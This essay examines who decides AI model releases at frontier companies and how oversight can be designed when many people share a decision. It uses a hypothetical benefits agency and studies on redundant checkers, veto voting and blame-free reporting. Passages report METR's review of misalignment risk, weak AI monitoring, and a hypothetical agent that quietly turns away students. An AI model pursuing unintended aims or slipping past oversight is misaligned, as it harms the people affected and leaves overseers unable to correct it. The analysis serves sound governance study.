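Sutskever described the board's preparations under oath on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His 52-page memo to the three outside directors had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

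The outside directors relied heavily on evidence that others had selected, like the directors in Pettigrew's study, whose information came mostly through one manager. The outside directors' secrecy may have been necessary, but it meant that nobody tested the evidence against Altman's reply. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

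No law or contract let the employees overrule the directors, who could have stayed and let most of the staff leave. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable, because the staff could move together and keep working with Altman. They also had a financial motive, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at 86 billion dollars, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had real authority over who ran OpenAI.

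The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision. They gave the public one vague sentence about candour, and employees who asked for examples got few answers. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, found in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

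Altman's relationship with the board before the crisis affected what directors knew about releases, although the crisis itself was not a fight over releasing a model. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman once told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review by a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so. Directors with the power to reverse a release can't use it in time if nobody tells them the release is coming.

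If the Safety and Security Committee tried to halt a release, it could meet the same resistance. Staff who expect to profit from the launch, or who think the committee is wrong, could threaten to leave again. But the committee has one advantage over the 2023 board. Its power to halt releases is part of the terms agreed with two attorneys general, who could object if the company ignored it.

### Forced and voluntary pauses

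None of the three companies' procedures gives a government a vote on ordinary releases. On 12 June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode. For those 19 days, approval from Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer was not enough to keep the models available.

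An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. One withdrawal and one request are limited evidence of a system, but a company that has seen the government force a withdrawal has good reason to treat a request as more than advice.

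Companies can also hold a model back themselves. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down and announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that initial training would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described the essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

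A delay in training comes well before any release decision, but it determines when there will be a model to release. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic is free to pause whenever it sees fit, but the policy does not specify who would decide. The announcement is also unclear. Its paragraph about the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), begins "We recently decided", and the "we" could be two executives, the board or a much larger group. Because the chief executive wrote the essay, readers will probably credit him with the decision.

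Investors did not react badly to the delay at first. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days when the essay came out, and ABC News reports that its shares rose by 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence about how shareholders would react to a longer pause, especially one that let a rival overtake the company.

### Outside reviewers and dismissed researchers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently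 ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

In November METR published a second assessment, based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year or so earlier, and said that the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help others speed up too.

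METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but had no power to stop a release. Timing also limits such reviewers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the two executives approve the Risk Report before a formal outside reviewer receives it. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and is asked to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report, but the review would still come after the executives' decision.

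Anthropic's policy requires a review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and must approve the choice of reviewer.

Reviewers depend on what staff are allowed to tell them, which is partly why a dispute at OpenAI is important. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

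OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

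Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about what staff may share outside it, even with trusted evaluators, and a researcher can break such a rule while raising a legitimate concern. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules allowed, and whether the company had treated similar breaches by other staff the same way. But colleagues can become more cautious without knowing who is right. If they now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, the people who approve releases will also get less information.

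Californian law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers able to investigate. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so a researcher who speaks to one may have to rely on the employer's own policy for protection.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most basic missing fact is how often anyone has refused to approve a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays to a release. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. If the committee had never intervened, that could be because its members were timid or because staff had fixed every problem before it met.

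Outsiders also can't tell how much influence the advisers have. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and employees can request a summary, but the company doesn't routinely disclose when its leadership rejected a recommendation. If the chief executive has always followed the group's advice, the group may in effect be making the decision, or it may have learned to recommend what the chief executive wants.

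Companies use some models for important work before the public knows they exist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model only as "Model 2". Claude, the company's own AI model, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. Readers cannot tell from the report whether Claude's comments changed anyone's mind.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust comments publicly in at least one place, the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). But federal officials would not disclose how the government's AI testing framework works, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). If a company holds back a model next year, the public may not be able to tell whether its chief executive, its board or a federal official decided.

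## How can oversight be designed for decisions made by many people?

When no single person controls a decision, an organisation can give several people control over parts of it. It can study the work before building a tool, spread oversight across layers and teams, require several approvals, record who contributed what, and separate investigations meant for learning from those meant for punishment. Researchers have tested requiring several approvals most thoroughly, with mixed results.

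To compare the designs, suppose that a public agency pays housing benefit on 100,000 claims and buys an AI system that checks the claims against tax and bank records. The system flags claims that look too high, and the agency may then stop the payments. Six people are each accountable for one decision.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What they can do | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
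| Whether to use the system | Evans, the director | Reject it or limit its use | Why is it better than the agency's existing checks? |
| Which records it uses | Fischer, the data manager | Leave out a source or send the model back to the supplier | Whose circumstances do these records get wrong? |
| What score triggers a flag | Grant, the head of fraud and error | Raise or lower the cut-off | How many correct claims does it flag for each wrong one? |
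| Whether a flagged claim is wrong | Hughes, a caseworker | Clear the claim or ask for evidence | What shows that the claim is wrong, apart from the flag? |
| Whether to stop the payment | Ivanov, the payments manager | Keep paying while checks continue | Why can't the payment continue until the claimant has replied? |
| Whether to reverse the decision | Jensen, the appeals officer | Restore the payment or suspend the system | What do the mistaken decisions have in common? |

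Each question is about something that the person can change. Suppose that 2,000 of the claims are too high. With a low cut-off, the system flags 1,500 of these, along with 4,500 correct claims. With a higher cut-off, it flags 1,000 of them, along with 1,000 correct claims. Raising the cut-off therefore spares 3,500 people with correct claims from an investigation but misses 500 more overpayments. Grant can be asked to defend that choice, but Hughes can't, because he sees only the claims that the system flags.

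### Checks where the outcome is still open

The table is useful only if it matches how the agency really works. The designers of the intensive care tool that Becker and Hoyer studied also had a clear but mistaken picture of who decided. The agency could avoid this mistake by having someone watch the caseworkers at work before it buys the system.

Suppose the observer finds that the payment software freezes any flagged claim after seven days unless somebody intervenes, and that caseworkers take nine days on average to open a file. According to the table, Hughes judges the claim and then Ivanov decides whether to stop the payment. In practice, the software has usually stopped it before either of them looks. More training for Hughes would not help the claimant pay her rent that week, so the agency would have to remove the automatic freeze or bring the review forward.

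Some mistakes need to be caught even earlier. If the tax records give only annual income, as in Robodebt, the system will wrongly flag people whose earnings vary. Hughes could correct these errors one at a time, but Fischer could prevent thousands of them by leaving out the annual figures. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it, which would add an even earlier check, when Evans can refuse the whole system.

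Most of the evidence for studying the work first shows what goes wrong without it. Nobody has compared a tool designed after such a study with a similar tool designed without one. Such a study can also only capture the work as it was before the tool changed it. In the operating-room experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the support system gave nurses more influence, which nobody could have observed in advance. The agency would therefore need to send the observer back once the system was running.

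### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for spreading oversight over people who work at different speeds. It came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany that brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They separate the task that the AI system helps with from the work of overseeing it, and divide the oversight into at least three layers:

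- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Hughes does this when he clears a flagged claim.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the work around it. Fischer does this if he notices that the system flags seasonal workers too often and has the supplier retrain it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The agency's table has nobody in this role, so the framework has already exposed a gap.

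People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening and watching what happens next. They can also pass a problem to another layer. For example, Hughes might see three fruit pickers in one week whose income the system has misjudged. He can clear their claims, but only Fischer can find out how many others there are.

Gaube and colleagues list conditions that each overseer needs. To monitor a decision, the overseer must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be practical at that moment. An agency could check these conditions for each person in the table. If Hughes can't see which record triggered a flag, for instance, being more diligent won't make up for the missing information.

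The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score, a technician can spot a shift in the scores of a whole group, and a compliance officer can judge whether the shift is unfair. Filling in the template also showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

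That danger is the main weakness of layered oversight. Hughes may clear fewer claims because he assumes Fischer has checked the data, while Fischer assumes caseworkers will catch whatever he misses. Commitment 8 of the EU's code for AI companies has a similar weakness. The template can show where duties overlap. But the researchers and their colleagues filled it in themselves, so their examples show that people can use it but not that it reduces harm.

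### Rules that a team shares

A diagram of layers can leave out how colleagues actually check one another. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, approached this through the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how groups manage their common affairs. Ostrom was interested in "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and that may not appear in any document. She sorted them into seven kinds, which would apply to the benefits agency as follows:

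- Position rules establish the jobs, such as caseworker and payments manager.
- Boundary rules determine who can enter or leave a job, for example after training.
- Choice rules determine what each person may do.
- Aggregation rules determine how several people's views become one decision.
- Information rules determine who can find out what.
- Payoff rules attach rewards and penalties to what people do.
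- Scope rules limit the possible outcomes, for example by forbidding the agency to stop a whole payment over a small discrepancy.

Morgan and colleagues applied the seven kinds to doctors in England and Wales. Each patient admitted to hospital has a named consultant, but the consultant relies on questioning junior doctors about their reasoning. This questioning gives the consultant information and teaches the juniors to judge cases for themselves. It works less well when the hierarchy makes juniors reluctant to speak. An AI system could weaken it further by taking over the tasks juniors learn from, leaving fewer people able to oversee the system later.

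The analysis also shows why appointing an overseer may change little. Suppose the agency tells Hughes to question the flags but still judges him by how many claims he closes each day. It has changed his position but not his payoffs, so he still loses by taking an hour to telephone an employer. An overseer's pay grade can also matter. A 2022 report cited by Morgan and colleagues found that the health service graded some data specialists as administrative or clerical staff, and that few such specialists held senior positions. People with that status may find it hard to tell a consultant that a model has stopped working.

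They conclude that "team in the loop" describes such oversight better than "human in the loop". Their account draws mainly on published literature, and they call for more research in real workplaces. Its practical weakness is that unwritten rules are hard to change by instruction. Evans can rewrite Hughes's targets in an afternoon, but a habit of deferring to senior staff may persist through several changes of director.

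### Giving several people the power to refuse

Suppose Grant proposes that the agency stop a payment only if at least two of three officers vote to stop it. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, give a reason to doubt that this is safer than leaving the decision to Ivanov.

Mohsen and Naumov count someone as responsible for a harmful outcome only if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. This is a stricter test than being pivotal, which depends on what the others actually did. A process has "peer k-oversight" if at least k members are responsible, in this sense, for every harmful outcome it can produce. If k is 2, for example, no harm can happen unless at least two people each had a chance to prevent it and didn't. Mohsen and Naumov have teams of AI agents in mind, but the members can equally be people.

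Suppose that all three officers vote at the same time to stop a correct payment. None of them could have saved it alone, because the other two votes were enough to stop it, so on this definition nobody is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov accept that most people would blame all three. Braham and van Hees's conditions would also count each officer as having contributed. But the claimant has lost her protection under either definition, because no officer could guarantee that her payment continued.

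Voting in turn doesn't solve the problem. If the first two officers vote to stop the payment, the third can't change the result. The first could not have guaranteed a different result, because the other two might have outvoted her. The second could have voted to continue, but the third might still have voted to stop.

Mohsen and Naumov describe a method for finding out how much better a process could be. It works backwards from the harm and gives each point a number, which is the largest number of people who could still be given the power to prevent it. For the vote taken in turn, the numbers are:

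- 0 once two officers have voted to stop the payment, because nothing can now save it;
- 1 if the first officer has voted to stop it and two votes remain;
- 2 at the start.

The agency could therefore make two people responsible for every wrongly stopped payment by redistributing the votes. Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible in this way, k people are enough to provide it. Here, Hughes could cast the first vote. If he votes to continue, he also casts the second vote, and otherwise Ivanov does. Ivanov always casts the third. Hughes can save the payment by voting to continue twice. Ivanov can save it whenever Hughes doesn't, because Ivanov casts both remaining votes if Hughes first votes to stop it, and the deciding vote if Hughes's two votes conflict.

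The arrangement is unrealistic for an office, but it in effect gives each man a veto. The agency could achieve the same thing by requiring both men to approve before it stops a payment. If it required all three officers to approve, all three would be responsible for any mistake.

A veto protects against only one kind of error. Suppose each officer wrongly approves stopping one in five correct payments and wrongly clears one in five overpaid claims. If their mistakes are independent, requiring two officers to approve a stop cuts wrongful stops from 20% to 4% of correct payments (0.2²). But it raises missed overpayments from 20% to 36% of overpaid claims (1 − 0.8²), because either officer can now let an overpayment continue. An agency might accept this trade-off for stopping someone's rent money, but prefer a single approval for sending a letter that asks for a payslip.

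The definition also leaves out what people know. Ivanov has the power to refuse even if nothing in the file suggests that the claim is correct. Mohsen and Naumov's method can therefore show how many people were able to prevent a harm, but not how many were likely to.

### Do two checkers see more than one?

Each extra checker might also make the others less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 led to calls for more of them. He identified three ways adding guards could make a site less secure. One guard might be working for the attackers and could defeat all the others. Guards might make less effort because they expected their colleagues to act, which he called social shirking. And managers who felt safer might take greater risks.

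Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the case for shirking depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every additional guard lowers each one's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, the effectiveness of the whole force is

E = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

where n is the number of guards and e is the effectiveness of each. Two guards are then 84% effective together, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. But if each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92% effective, and a sixth makes hardly any difference.

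Bunn thought the second version more plausible, because experienced operators protect many sites with large forces, but he said there was no public data on the real curve. He also noted that extra guards let a site require two people for any critical task, which protects against a traitor. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three problems in *How a System Backfires* and found that the danger from infiltrators could make adding guards backfire, and that shirking made this worse. Those results follow from the model's assumptions, so they can't show how real guards behave.

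In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. But when partners expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

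A machine may have the same effect as a human partner. In a later study by Cymek and colleagues, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards and, according to Robohub, found fewer when they worked in a team with a robot. The session lasted about 90 minutes, and one of the researchers expected a greater loss of motivation over long, routine shifts. If so, sharing his work with a machine may already be making Hughes less careful, before the agency adds a second officer.

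Breast cancer screening provides evidence on double checking by professionals, because in many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined the results of earlier studies in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* (2008) and found that double reading detected about 10% more cancers than single reading. In programmes with a procedure for settling disagreements between the readers, double reading detected about 8% more cancers and led to about 6% fewer women being recalled for further tests.

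A second reader helps, but less than a fully independent one would. If two readers each find 80% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they should find 96%, a fifth more than either would alone. But some tumours are probably hard for anyone to see, so both readers miss them. Knowing the first reader's verdict may also make the second less effective. In a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), pairs detected a larger share of cancers when the second reader did not know what the first had decided.

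The second check doesn't always have to come from a person. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reported by Hernström and colleagues in 2025, an AI system helped identify which mammograms most needed a second radiologist. It sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than under standard double reading, and the programme detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading.

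This evidence suggests that the benefits agency should make the second approval as independent as possible. Ivanov should look at the claimant's payslips before he reads Hughes's conclusion, so that the two men don't both depend on the same faulty tax record. The agency should also tell each of them how accurate his own decisions were. Both measures take time, which is a good reason to reserve double approval for decisions that could make someone lose her home.

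### A record of who contributed what

Even with two approvals, most of what Hughes and Ivanov know comes from other people. A record of the decision can show where each part came from. For one claim, it might contain four short entries:

1. Fischer supplied the annual income figure, with a note that it doesn't show monthly earnings.
2. Grant set the cut-off that triggered the flag.
3. Hughes objected that the claimant worked only in summer.
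4. Ivanov approved stopping the payment and gave his reason for rejecting the objection.

If the claimant appeals, Jensen can ask Ivanov about the objection and Fischer about the income figure, so nobody who made only part of the decision has to answer for all of it.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes accountability in stages much like the parts of Bovens's definition. A record helps mainly with the first stage, giving information. Jensen still has to ask the questions, and someone has to be able to act on the answers.

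The record also has to reach the next person before they decide. Officials left the lawyers' written warning about Robodebt out of the Cabinet proposal, so it helped investigators years later but did not protect the people who received false debts. At the agency, Hughes's objection should appear on the screen where Ivanov approves the decision, and the software should require him to answer it before continuing.

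The greatest risk is that people will write records to protect themselves, as the managers who signed the statements in TSB's 972-page memo may have done. Cranefield and Oren also cite research by James March and Johan Olsen suggesting that people who expect to account for their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Hughes might object to every claim so that no mistake could be traced to him. Short entries and regular checks on whether objections were justified could discourage defensive entries, but researchers have not yet shown that such records improve decisions.

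AI agents would make a complete record impractical. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each decision to decline a meeting may be reasonable, but over a week the agent may turn away mostly students who need supervision. Someone approving one message at a time would not notice this. Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the agent's supervisor write down in advance its purposes and limits, the values it should respect, and when it must ask for help. She would then check its behaviour for patterns and revise the instructions.

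Baum and colleagues argue that the supervisor owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She can avoid blame if she can justify what happened or has a good excuse. They also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided up, so the supervisor and the company that built the agent can each owe a full explanation.

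However, they limit their account to a single supervisor. They say an oversight system could be built for several supervisors, but that the analysis of responsibility is hard to extend to them. They also exclude cases where the supervisor is an institution. Both limits would exclude the benefits agency. If Evans, Fischer and Grant each wrote part of an agent's instructions, a record could show who wrote each part, but not who should explain a harm that came from combining parts that were reasonable on their own.

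### Learning from mistakes without punishing them

People will be less willing to supply an honest record if their employer may use it to dismiss them. International aviation rules address this problem by making the prevention of further accidents the only aim of an accident investigation and leaving blame and liability to other proceedings. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

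The best evidence for this separation is that people report more mistakes when it is in place. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, but an organisation can only correct the mistakes it knows about.

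At the benefits agency, a small team outside the chain of command could investigate wrongly stopped payments. Hughes might tell the team that he spends two minutes on each file because he can't otherwise meet his target. The agency would promise not to discipline him for saying so. If someone suspected him of deliberately rejecting certain claimants, a separate investigator could still examine the files, but could not use what he had told the team.

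This protection can look like a way to let officials escape accountability. It would be hard to justify protecting someone who had knowingly hidden legal advice, so the agency would have to exclude deliberate and reckless conduct. Staff might not trust the agency to draw that line fairly. A learning team's findings could also be too vague to use, which was Thompson's objection to the commission on the September 2001 attacks. To avoid this, the team can say who did what in a confidential report without recommending a punishment.

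The claimant needs something different from either investigation. Cranefield and Oren list remedies besides punishment, including correcting the error, paying compensation and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. Jensen can restore a payment the same day, without waiting to find out whose fault it was.

Aeroplane crashes are also easier to notice than the agency's mistakes. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may not appeal, because she does not know that she can or is too busy looking for somewhere to live. The learning team would miss her case if it studied only successful appeals, so it would have to re-examine a random sample of all stopped payments, including unchallenged ones.
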